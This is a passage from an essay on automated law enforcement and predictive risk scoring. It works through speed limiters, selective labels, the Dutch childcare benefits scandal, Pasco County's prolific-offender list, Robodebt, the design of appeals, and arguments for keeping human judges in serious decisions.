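These arguments don't justify leaving room for assault. Nobody needs further assaults to learn that the rule against them is a good one, and victims shouldn't have to suffer for other people's moral education. Thomas admits that his case for restraint is weakest for premeditated murder, although he still opposes unlimited policing even of serious crimes. The difficult questions about assault concern borderline cases, such as how much force someone may use in self-defence, and a court can settle those only if someone has been able to fight back.

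Experiments with a rule are easiest to defend where the conduct mainly affects consenting adults and people disagree about whether it is wrong. Sodomy laws fit that description, and drug laws fit it in part. Experiments are also easier to defend where the people a rule burdens had no say in making it, as with apartheid or segregation. Drunk driving fits neither description, since the people at risk haven't consented and can vote for the limit like anyone else. Shiffrin's argument applies to different rules, those that depend on how one person ought to treat another, such as the duty of good faith. Enforcing these rules by machine would first require deciding how the people involved ought to treat each other.

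Speeding falls in between. It puts other people at risk, but the right limit for a particular road is open to dispute, and violations provide useful information about it. American traffic engineers have long set limits partly by measuring how fast most drivers go, often using the speed that 85% of them stay at or below. If every car had a limiter, that measurement would mostly show the existing limit. An override could preserve some of the information if the limiter recorded where and when drivers used it and the road authority looked for places where many of them did.

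## Measures based on predicted conduct

A speed limiter in every new car would restrain both careful and reckless drivers. An authority can leave most careful drivers alone if it restrains only the people it expects to offend, but then it has to act on a forecast. New York's limiter order is a simple example, because it relies on the owner's record of camera violations.

### From records to a measure

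More elaborate systems base the forecast on other people's records. Suppose a city wants to predict which drivers will speed past a school next year. It collects the records of thousands of drivers, including their age, car, earlier fines and whether they later sped. A program finds the features that tended to go with speeding and gives each one a weight. It then adds up the weights for a new driver and produces a score, such as a 60% chance of speeding. Someone at the city picks a threshold, and every driver above it gets a speed limiter. Other authorities send police to a person's home, keep a defendant in jail or stop a benefit payment on the basis of a high score.

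People still make the important choices in this process. The weights come from the data, but *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a book on fairness in machine learning, points out that somebody has to decide what the program should predict. Officials often choose whatever is easiest to count. Police would like to know who commits crimes, but they have records only of the people they arrest, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. A model trained on arrests therefore partly predicts where the police will look. Even a perfect forecast of crime would not show whether visiting a likely offender makes him less likely to offend, which police could learn only by experiment.

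### What a score means for one person

The book chapter describes a highly skilled driver who wants to insure a bright red sports car. The insurer charges him more because cars like his have more accidents. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer calls such rules "statistically sound but nonuniversal generalizations", since they are true of the group but not of every member. The insurer could fit a device that records how he drives, but it would still have to compare his recordings with other drivers'. More data puts him in a smaller, more suitable group, but the forecast still depends on what other people did.

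Suppose the city scores 1,000 drivers and its scores are exactly right for each group. The table shows what the drivers would do if the city left them alone.

| Score | Drivers | Would speed past the school | Would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 5% | 600 | 30 | 570 |

If the city fits limiters to the top group, it restrains 40 drivers who would have kept to the limit and misses 90 of the 150 who would have exceeded it. If it adds the middle group, it stops 120 of the 150 but restrains 280 drivers needlessly. This happens even though the scores are correct. The city can't pick out the 40 drivers in the top group who would have kept to the limit, because all 100 drivers in that group have the same score.

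The imaginary scores in the table predict about as well as real ones. Analysts often measure a model by how often it gives a higher score to a random person who goes on to do the predicted thing than to a random person who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5, and the book chapter gives 0.7 to 0.8 as typical for models in use. The scores in the table would get about 0.78.

A score of 60% is still useful. A driver in the top group is twelve times as likely to speed as one in the bottom group, which is a good enough reason to send him a warning letter but a much worse reason to lock him up. If the question were whether he had sped last year, a witness or a photograph might distinguish him from the other 99 drivers. The best evidence about next year is how he drives that year, which nobody can observe yet.

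### Nothing to deny

A driver accused of speeding can deny it, or admit it and explain that his wife was in labour. If the city instead puts a speed limiter in his car because it predicts that he will speed, he has no act to deny or explain. He can promise to keep to the limit, but so can drivers who will go on to break it. He may be able to show that the city mixed up his records with someone else's, miscalculated his risk score or chose too harsh a response to the risk, but he can't show that he would have kept to the limit.

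A driver who must use a speed limiter because officials predict he will speed cannot disprove the prediction by waiting. If he drives for a year with the limiter and never speeds, officials can say that the limiter worked, and if he disables it and speeds, they can say that they were right about him. By contrast, a sober driver wrongly blocked by an alcohol sensor can prove the error with a blood test the same evening.

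Many people will not know that there is a forecast to challenge. *Big Data and Due Process* concludes that people's existing rights to see and review their health and credit records are inadequate against predictions, partly because people rarely know how others are using their data. Correcting a record also does little for someone whose record is accurate but who objects to what an authority infers from it.

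It is easier for a person to disprove a forecast that he will offend if the measure leaves him able to offend. Under observation, he can build up a good record, and the authority could agree in advance to stop watching after six months without an offence. But a detained person can't show how he would have behaved if free. An expiry date helps in both cases, because the authority then has to justify the measure again and the person doesn't have to disprove the forecast.

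### Outcomes that nobody observes

The authority faces the same difficulty, because it can check its forecasts only for the people it left alone. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 defendants each have a 60% predicted risk of reoffending. Judges jail the 70 who worry them most and release the other 30. Six of the 30 commit a crime, so the court's records show a reoffending rate of 20% for defendants with that predicted risk.

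If the score was right, another 54 defendants would have offended if released, all of them among the 70 in jail. But the records would look the same if none of the 70 would have offended. Anyone who trained a new model on these records would have to guess which of the 70 would have offended.

Surveillance causes the opposite distortion, because police find more offences among people they watch. Suppose 30 people in a group of 100 commit some minor offence each year, and the police normally notice one offender in ten. They will catch three. If they watch a second, similar group closely enough to notice half the offenders, they will catch 15. The second group will seem to have five times as many offenders, though both behaved the same way, and the forecast that led the police to watch it will seem accurate.

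An authority can get better evidence by randomly exempting some high-scoring people. If the city ordered limiters for only 80 of its top 100 drivers, chosen by lot, it could see whether about 12 of the other 20 sped, as predicted. This is easy to defend for benefit checks but much harder for violent crime, where the authority would knowingly leave some dangerous people free. A court could use the result to judge whether the score was accurate, but not whether a particular driver would have sped without a limiter.

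### The presumption of innocence

In 2013 Ian Kerr, the critic of digital locks, and Jessica Earle argued that predictions threaten the presumption of innocence when a government or company makes them to reduce somebody else's options. They did not object to a lawyer predicting how a court will rule so that her client can stay out of trouble. One of their examples is a predictive no-fly list, which lets a government keep a traveller off a plane on the basis of a forecast alone. Before such lists existed, a government generally needed good reason to think that the traveller was committing an offence.

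Lawyers usually take the presumption of innocence to mean that prosecutors must prove their case. Kerr and Earle also included related protections, such as a fair hearing, the chance to question accusers, and reasons that a person can challenge on appeal. They saw these protections as a general limit on what a government may assume about someone without evidence that the person has had a chance to test. They wanted people to be able to examine and contest the forecasts that affect them, though they did not call for a ban on prediction.

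Their argument fails on the narrow meaning, because a limiter or a no-fly list doesn't convict anybody. In 1987 the US Supreme Court upheld a law that lets federal judges detain dangerous defendants before trial, reasoning that such detention is not punishment. The broader meaning is more persuasive because it protects something Hart valued, people's ability to foresee official interference and avoid it through their own choices. New York's order largely preserves this ability, since an owner who keeps his car under the limit near schools will not receive one, but a score that rises because of someone's neighbourhood or friends does not.

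Defenders of prediction reply that courts and insurers have always relied on forecasts. A judge who refuses bail is predicting that the defendant will flee or commit a crime. Parole boards predict whether prisoners will reoffend, and insurers charge young drivers more because young drivers crash more. Officials often made these forecasts by instinct, but psychologists have compared expert judgement with simple formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. If a court rejects a risk score, the judge still has to predict what the defendant will do, and will probably do so less accurately.

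The earlier use of forecasts in bail, parole and insurance is a good answer to anyone who objects only to the machine, but a weaker one to Kerr and Earle, because those forecasts came with protections. The bail law that the Supreme Court upheld gave defendants a hearing, a lawyer and the chance to question witnesses, and their detention would end with the trial. A prisoner who is refused parole is still serving a sentence for something he did. A driver can try another insurer, and many American states limit how far car insurers may count events such as a death in the family, even if those events predict claims. An authority that acts on a forecast without offering a hearing therefore can't use bail to justify what it does.

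### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact amount later, so parents sometimes have to return money. In 2013 the tax administration, which ran the scheme, began to use a model that scored applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a high score immediately stopped the family's payments and sent the case to an official, who could not see what had produced the score.

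The model gave higher scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that the authorities were up to twice as likely to select parents of foreign descent for checks (NL Times, *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). The tax administration has said it stopped using data on dual nationality in the model in October 2018, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

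The prediction was at fault for the discrimination and the unexplained scores, but not for the obstacle to appeal. The model scored applications that parents had already made, so an official could check whether an application was accurate, and the parents could have defended it if they had known what was supposedly wrong with it. Amnesty International found that the tax administration consistently refused to tell them.

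Rules set by people also made the consequences severe. A missing signature or a late contribution to the childcare fees was enough for the administration to reclaim everything it had paid. If parents it had labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, it assumed without checking that they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and refused to let them repay in instalments. The administration also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to pursue parents whether or not they had done anything wrong.

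A perfect model would still have flagged the mother who forgot a signature, and those rules would still have ruined her. If officials had kept the flawed model but phoned parents with high scores to ask for the signature, they would have phoned foreign parents more often. That would still have been discrimination, but far fewer families would have lost their homes. Australia's Robodebt scheme also did great harm by raising debts automatically, without predicting anyone's conduct.

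The scandal became public in 2018 and brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for discriminatory practices, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). The administration had no legal basis for the blacklist, and much of the information on it was wrong, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*.

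About 69,000 people asked for compensation. The government recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims and awarded each at least €30,000, according to the official announcement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). By March 2026, about 19,000 parents had also claimed for further losses, such as a house or a job, and 3,300 had received a settlement (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, 2026).

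Many of the awards may have been mistakes. The government counted parents as victims if the tax administration had stopped their payments without sending a letter that gave them a chance to respond. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of those compensated were not victims, and that politicians had blocked the use of records showing which parents had received letters. Officials had warned about this from the start, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said it could not give a figure without reassessing every file. The test is sensible in principle because it treats the lost chance to respond as an injury whether or not the application was accurate, but it works only if officials check who had that chance.

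Dutch authorities have not settled the wider question. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

### Pasco County

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, in 2011 and promised to stop crimes before they happened. From September 2015 his analysts kept a list of "prolific offenders". McGrory and Bedi (2020) explained in *Targeted*, an investigation for the Tampa Bay Times, how people got onto it. They received points for every arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for being a suspect. Their scores also went up if they appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months a computer produced a pool of names, from which analysts chose 100 by hand. The sheriff's office devised the scoring system itself, unlike the Dutch model, which had partly learned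 its own.

Deputies then visited the people on the list, often at night. In five years the programme targeted nearly 1,000 people, at least one in ten of them under 18, and deputies made more than 12,500 checks. They went at least 21 times in about four months to the home of Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old whose only charges were for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend. They also looked for minor violations and fined one teenager's mother $2,500 for keeping five chickens in her backyard. A former corporal said his captain had told him to make the visits aggressive enough that families would want to move.

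Good behaviour did not get people off the list. Dalanea Taylor had been out of prison for nine months without another arrest when deputies knocked on her door on New Year's Day 2018. They noted that she was staying out of trouble but told a family friend they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years". The manual described people on the list as unlikely to reform, and a criminologist who read it found no way for residents to learn that they were on the list or to appeal.

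The scoring itself was poor, because counting dropped charges and reports in which the person scored was the victim would make any forecast worse. The predictions could also be self-fulfilling, since an arrest added points and deputies were visiting people to look for reasons to arrest them. But the scores did not require deputies to harass families. In neighbouring Pinellas County, several agencies monitored teenagers with at least five felony arrests in a year, and took social workers and counsellors with them. Pasco's deputies were supposed to hand out a card listing 20 organisations that might help.

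The sheriff's office said that objective data reduced bias and that burglaries and thefts had fallen since 2011. McGrory and Bedi compared Pasco with the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby. Property crime had fallen by a similar amount there, and violent crime had risen only in Pasco. The comparison can't prove what caused the difference, but it is far better evidence about the programme than the later conduct of the people on its list. Other police forces had already ended similar programmes. Los Angeles ended its scoring system in August 2018 after an inspector general found that half of the 637 people in it had no more than one arrest for violent crime, and Chicago ended its own in November 2019.

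Taylor and three other residents sued in March 2021. A judge dismissed their equal protection claim a year later but let other claims continue, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reports that the sheriff's office told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list. The parties settled on 4 December 2024, just before the trial. Wilson (2024), in *Case Closed*, published by the law firm that represented the residents, reports that the sheriff admitted the visits had violated the Constitution by going beyond what any member of the public may do at a stranger's door, interfering with family relationships, and infringing the residents' liberty without due process. He also promised never to revive the programme.

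The sheriff's office paid $105,000 and gave a different account of the settlement. In a statement quoted in FOX 13's *Pasco Sheriff's Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*, it called the deal "strictly a financial decision" and said a court had found its written policies constitutional. All three admissions concern what deputies did on the visits, not the scoring. The residents' lawyers had hundreds of hours of body-camera video of those visits, so they did not have to prove the forecasts about their clients were wrong.

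## Automatic penalties and the steps of an appeal

Residents on Pasco County's list had no procedure for challenging their scores, so four of them had to sue. A driver who gets an automatic speeding fine is formally in a better position, because the fine is for something he allegedly did at a particular time and place, and he normally has a legal right to contest it. But that right does little good if any step of the appeal fails.

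### What an appeal needs

If a camera fines the man who drove his wife to hospital, his appeal has to get through six steps to do any good.

1. He has to find out about the penalty while he can still contest it. A camera system writes to the car's registered owner, who may have moved house or lent someone the car. This driver will remember the journey when the letter comes. Most people couldn't say how fast they were going on an ordinary road three weeks ago.
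2. He has to know the reasons. A photograph, a speed and a limit are enough for a driver who admits speeding and pleads necessity. A driver who thinks the camera was wrong also needs its technical records.
3. Someone has to hear him. An online form with boxes for "I was not driving" and "I had sold the car" has no room for a wife in labour.
4. The penalty has to wait. Dutch officials stopped some families' childcare payments as soon as a model gave them a high score, and winning later is limited help to a family that has already lost its home.
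5. The person who hears him needs the power to cancel the fine. A clerk who may only check that the number plate matches the photograph cannot do that.
6. If he wins, the decision has to affect other cases. The authority should treat the next driver in his position the same way, and fix any fault that his appeal exposed.

Automation can leave all these steps intact, and statutes guarantee some of them. Software could send the driver his photograph within minutes and suspend the fine as soon as he objected. But an automatic penalty costs the authority almost nothing to issue, while an appeal still takes the driver an evening or a day off work. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, compare this to telephone menus that keep the public away from anyone who could help. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the American law professor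 Harry Surden drew on automatic copyright takedowns to propose that appealing a penalty should be as easy as imposing it.

Discounts for quick payment make the imbalance worse. Suppose a £100 fine falls to £50 if the driver pays within two weeks, but he loses the discount if he appeals. If he has a 40% chance of winning, appealing will cost him £60 on average, so paying the £50 is cheaper even before he counts his time. An authority could collect money this way from many people with reasonable cases. It could avoid this by keeping the discount open until it has decided the appeal.

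### Who has to prove what

In a criminal trial the prosecution has to prove its case. A camera's record usually provides most of the proof, because courts commonly presume that an approved device was accurate unless the driver produces evidence that it wasn't. The legal burden may still be on the state, but a driver without such evidence loses. Richard Keedwell spent £30,000 looking for such evidence and lost his case.

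In 2026 New York City sent a $50 speeding ticket to the Volo Museum in Illinois for its copy of the car from the television series *Knight Rider*, which the museum said had never left its exhibit. City staff review violations before they mail the tickets, according to Fortune (2026), so a person had presumably looked at this one. The museum had unusually good evidence against the ticket because it could point to a car on public display several states away, whereas few owners could prove that their car was in the garage overnight.

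Drivers can spot some mistakes themselves. The Singapore Police Force's *Traffic Police To Void Demerit Points And Issue Refunds For Speeding Tickets* (2026) covers 1,523 tickets that the police issued in error between 30 October and 8 December 2025, because three cameras on an expressway enforced a limit of 70 km/h where the real limit was 80 km/h. A careful driver could have noticed the error by comparing the limit the police applied with the road sign.

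A fault in England was much harder to spot. On some motorways and major roads there, signs change the speed limit with the traffic, and cameras are supposed to enforce whatever limit the signs show. Some cameras lagged behind the signs, according to Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding*. If a sign went from 50 mph to 70 and the camera kept enforcing 50, a driver who obeyed the sign could get a speeding notice. His only evidence against the photograph and measured speed was his memory of the sign. The authorities held the data that could have shown the delay.

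National Highways, the government company that runs these roads, reported in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) that it had identified about 2,650 false activations since 2021, out of more than 6 million on the affected roads. Not every activation led to a penalty. The company promised that drivers would get their money back and have any wrongly issued penalty points removed.

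The fault came to light because one driver challenged a speeding allegation on the M5. Avon and Somerset Police flagged his case in January 2025, according to Auto Express. Highways Magazine reports that National Highways told the transport department in September and that ministers learned in October that the problem was national. The public heard in mid-December. In a statement on Parallel Parliament's *Roads Infrastructure* (2025), the minister explained that the government had not wanted to "undermine public confidence in enforcement" before it had a solution ready. The concern about how other people would drive was fair, but for two months the government withheld the fact that a wrongly accused driver most needed.

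The official guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, told drivers who thought they were affected to wait for the police to contact them, so they had to rely on the authorities to find the authorities' own mistakes. The transport department announced an independent investigation on 19 January 2026, according to ORR (2026), Britain's rail and road regulator.

### When most appeals are unfounded

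The English cameras were right more than 99.9% of the time, which suggests another difficulty for a person with a good case, because the more accurate a system is, the smaller the share of appeals that deserve to succeed.

A hypothetical authority issues a million penalties, and 1% of them are wrong. Half of those wrongly penalised appeal, as do 2% of those correctly penalised, who misunderstand the rule or hope to get lucky. The table shows what happens as the error rate falls. Its last row uses roughly the English rate of false activations.

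| Penalties that are wrong | Justified appeals | Unjustified appeals | Share of appeals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 | 19,800 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 19,980 | 2.4% |
| 0.04% | 200 | 19,992 | 1% |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% is a great improvement, since 9,000 fewer people get a penalty they don't deserve. But a reviewer who dismisses every appeal without reading it is now wrong about once in forty cases instead of once in five. Dismissing them all starts to look sensible, and the authority has less reason to pay for more careful review.

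Conscientious reviewers also start to look bad as wrong penalties become rarer. Suppose they uphold 90% of justified appeals and mistakenly uphold 5% of the others. When 1% of penalties are wrong, they cancel 5,490 penalties, and 82% of those cancellations are correct. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, they cancel 1,449, and only 31% are correct. An auditor might conclude that the reviewers had become too lenient, though they judge appeals as accurately as before. They still clear 450 people who did nothing wrong, while 999 speeders escape a fine. When the fine is small, that trade-off seems well worth accepting.

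The result depends on assumptions about who appeals, which are invented for illustration. If only 0.2% of correctly penalised people appealed, about 20% of appeals would still be justified at the lower error rate. An authority can discourage hopeless appeals by sending the photograph with the notice. A fee would too, but it would also put off people with good cases.

Machine errors also tend to share a cause, so one well-founded appeal can reveal other wrongly issued fines. If the police had dismissed the M5 driver's complaint because nearly all such complaints are unfounded, the other false activations might have gone unnoticed. Reviewers would do better to sort appeals by camera and time than to weigh each one against the system's overall accuracy. Ten complaints about the same camera, all concerning activations within seconds of a sign changing, are good evidence of a fault even in a system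 that is right 99.96% of the time.

### One speed limit, 52 programs

The errors in England and Singapore were factual, but a program can also apply a doubtful reading of the law to correct facts. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues tested how much room for interpretation even a simple speed limit leaves.

Four academics recorded the speed of a Toyota Prius on an hour-long commute and compiled the speed limits along the route. They then asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year students at the US Military Academy at West Point and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). One group was told to implement "the letter of the law". Another worked from a detailed written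 specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

The Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability* reports that the programs issued anything from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The written specification narrowed these differences but did not remove them. Hartzog and colleagues later wrote that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in an hour, on a route where the police never stationed more than two cars.

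The gap in ticket counts can come from how each program defines a violation. Suppose the car reports its speed every second and drifts 2 mph over the limit on three hills, for 100 seconds each time. A program that counts readings issues 300 tickets, one that counts unbroken stretches issues three, and one that ignores anything less than 5 mph over the limit issues none. If the car dips to the limit for a second halfway up a hill, the program that counts stretches issues a fourth ticket. In the experiment, hills did push the car over the limit even when its cruise control was set to the limit.

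The experiment doesn't show that programmers are less consistent than the police, because officers also choose their own thresholds and the experiment had no group of officers for comparison. A legislature could also settle the question once, so that every driver gets the same treatment. Until somebody settles it, programmers are making the choice, possibly without realising it. The driver with 300 tickets has to argue that three hills are three offences at most, because disputing his speed won't help. He needs to make that argument to someone who has the authority to accept it and can get the program changed, or he will get another 300 tickets tomorrow. Robohub reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive under their own programs, all but one refused, and the other would have written in a secret exemption for herself.

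Adding a lawyer to a development team may not stop its software from misapplying the law. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, asked fifteen teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into software that would tell people how the law applied to them. Six teams paired a computer scientist with a senior law student. Even those teams mostly built tools that gave wrong legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is, and the participants didn't notice. These were students working on a single statute, and professionals might do better. Still, if developers can't see their own misreadings, the people affected by the software have to be able to point them out.

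### The case for some inefficiency

Hartzog and colleagues concluded that governments should deliberately keep enforcement somewhat inefficient. They divide enforcement into surveillance (detecting a possible offence), analysis (deciding whether someone is guilty) and action (imposing the penalty). If a government automates one stage, they argue, it should preserve or add human judgement and delay at another. A city that uses cameras to detect offences should have people review the evidence, and one that issues penalties automatically should have people hear the appeals.

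Part of their reasoning is that legislators wrote most laws assuming that enforcement would be expensive and therefore patchy. An hour's drive could lead to 500 tickets because that assumption no longer held. If an officer had to spend two minutes on each ticket, issuing them all would take nearly seventeen hours, and the city would soon find a more sensible way to count offences.

One example is Steve Silva, a police officer in Modesto, California, who personally approved every red-light ticket. He got about 40 cases each morning, spent a few hours on them and rejected about 20%, which saved those drivers from having to appeal. Most of the reasons he gave were about poor evidence, such as a blurred photograph or a large vehicle blocking the line. His work is therefore better evidence that people can catch machine errors than that they will show mercy to someone with a good excuse. Iowa City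 banned automatic traffic enforcement unless an officer was there to witness the offence and issue the ticket. That would let the hospital driver explain himself at the roadside, but it also gives up most of the advantage of having cameras.

Hartzog and colleagues admit that officers can use discretion to single out members of racial minorities, and that automatic enforcement could reduce this. People also struggle to keep reviewing cases as fast as a machine produces them. Custers cites research on licence-plate readers that produce so many alerts that officers frequently switch them off.

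Their argument is weaker where it treats inefficiency as good in itself. A six-month wait for a hearing is inefficient and harms the driver. They also want to leave room for countermeasures, such as ways of evading surveillance, but these mostly help people with the skill or money to use them. Delay does more good when it slows the authority before it issues a penalty than when it makes the accused wait afterwards. Relying on appeals alone would also be a problem because a busy reviewer may treat them all as unfounded.

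### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the Robodebt scheme from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid, some dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging". Officials calculated benefits fortnightly, but the tax office's income figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. The system spread the total evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the income people had reported at the time.

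For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose her job and receive benefits for the other 13, truthfully reporting no earnings. Her tax record shows A$26,000. The system divides this by 26 and assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she reported none. Under a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she was entitled to the A$6,500 she received. The system calculates that she was entitled to A$50 a fortnight, or A$650, and raises a debt of A$5,850.

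Both sets of records are correct, and the error comes from the averaging. The method works only for people with steady incomes, and many people claim benefits because their income has stopped. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in its preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

The method also shifted the burden of proof to the woman, who could clear the debt only by showing that she had earned nothing in 13 particular fortnights, perhaps five years earlier, possibly with records from an employer that had since closed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that some people could not respond to the letters at all because of disability or distress. The government passed some of the debts to private collectors,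 who had an incentive to mention the measures the government could take against people who didn't pay.

Mortgage Business reports that the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, published by the Prime Minister of Australia, gives a higher government count of more than 500,000 victims. Canberra Daily links the scheme to suicides.

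Some people did get a hearing at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could overturn their debts. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a tribunal member, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the scheme was unlawful. The department neither appealed nor stopped averaging incomes. According to The Canberra Times, an appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public. By accepting these losses, the department kept the tribunal's reasoning from other people with the same kind of debt. The Royal Commission counted at least 424 tribunal cases about averaging, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. That is roughly one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt.

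Officials chose to carry on despite those decisions, though the software did not prevent the department from following them. They could have ignored a tribunal just as easily if clerks had done the averaging by hand.

The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in 2019, and that November the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020 it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims and reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, made in July 2023, aimed to stop officials from ignoring tribunal decisions again. Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024, and the new one has a panel for cases that raise issues of wider importance.

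## Whether some decisions should be made by people

Robodebt's calculations were wrong for many people with irregular incomes, so it is easy to see why an official should have checked them. It is less clear what people would lose if a machine decided at least as well as the official it replaced. Critics who object only to machine errors would have no complaint, but others think a person should still make some decisions because of what judges and officials owe the people they decide about.

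Two hypothetical decisions help test these arguments. In the first, a system that reads number plates fines a driver £70 for staying twenty minutes too long in a car park. In the second, a program sets the prison term of a man who has pleaded guilty to robbery. Neither system makes more mistakes than the people who used to do the job.

This is easier to imagine for the parking fine, since a clock can show whether the car overstayed. Nothing comparable shows whether the robber should get four years or six. The program might be better than a judge at predicting whether he will rob again, or come closer to what a panel of experienced judges would decide, but somebody has to choose which of these counts as accuracy. Two programs can also make the same number of mistakes and treat defendants very differently. In 1,000 cases, one might give 90 sentences that are too long and 10 that are too short,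 and the other the reverse. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka (2026) gives the example of a bank that would rather turn away some reliable borrowers than lend to a risky one, and so doesn't want its software to be as accurate as possible. People have to make choices like this even if a machine then makes every decision.

### Someone who knows what the sentence means

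Susienka mainly argues that somebody must bear the moral weight of a decision that will change another person's life, even when the decision is correct. She relies on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are human moral agents. A judge shows this respect by understanding what prison will do to the particular man being sentenced, deciding that the sentence is right and telling him so. Someone who only reads out a program's result has not taken responsibility for it. Susienka thinks a machine can't do the judge's part, because it isn't conscious of itself and doesn't share the vulnerability that lets people feel compassion for each other.

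Nobody feels a heavy responsibility for issuing a parking fine, and few people would want anyone to. The driver wants the fine to be correct and wants to be able to reach someone if it isn't. Susienka limits her argument to high-stakes decisions, especially those of judges and doctors, who already have duties to the person in front of them.

Her argument is much stronger for the prison sentence, though a human judge who sentences thirty people in a morning may not give the robber much recognition either. Susienka would count that as a failing in the judge, and the robber could fairly complain about it. But a right to a human decision would guarantee him only a judge capable of recognising him.

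The judge also does not have to work out the sentence alone. Susienka asks that a person endorse the decision for this defendant, knowing what it will mean for his life. A judge who studied the program's proposal, listened to the defendant and then adopted the proposal would seem to do that. Susienka doubts that this would happen often, because people tend to go along with the machine. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that supervisors may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control. A court would next need to ask whether its own judges tend to go along with the program.

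Susienka overstates her objection to statistics. She says that she deserves "a judgment about my case, not a report about people like me", and that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But a robber with a 60% chance of reoffending differs from one with a 5% chance, and judges also rely on what they remember of people they have sentenced before. Her point about recognition doesn't depend on her claim about probability.

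She also thinks that handing over serious decisions harms the people who hand them over. A judge who has to impose a sentence herself may come to doubt that the law is fair, whereas a program can apply it 10,000 times without any such doubt arising. Susienka fears that citizens who leave such decisions to machines will stop feeling responsible for their society. Guenther similarly worries that people lose abilities they no longer need, but Susienka's concern covers officials and voters as well as offenders.

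A defendant could give up the recognition owed to him. Susienka would let someone choose an AI judge, for example because his country's courts have a history of treating people like him unfairly. But if she is right about citizens, his choice could still weaken other people's sense of responsibility.

### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, argue that in a democracy the people who make decisions should be open to the same kind of decision themselves, which they call role-reversibility. Their main example is the criminal jury, although they accept that juries did not originate for this reason. A juror who could one day be a defendant judges knowing that she might have been in his place, so citizens judge each other as equals. They expect that machine error will eventually stop being a reason to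 keep human judges, so their defence of human judges doesn't depend on accuracy. In their view, courts will be ready for machines as judges when machines can also be defendants.

This fits a jury better than a judge. A judge can be sent to prison for robbery, but most judges probably find that hard to imagine. Yet in most American states the judge, not the jury, normally sets a robber's prison sentence.

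It also matters who counts as the decision-maker. Unlike a camera, a traffic warden who drives can get a parking ticket, but so can the councillors who set the charges, whether a warden or a camera enforces them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in another way. One such end might be to stop people from imposing on others what they would never accept themselves. For parking, it may be enough that the councillors can be fined too. That is less reassuring for robbery, because few legislators expect to face the sentences they write.

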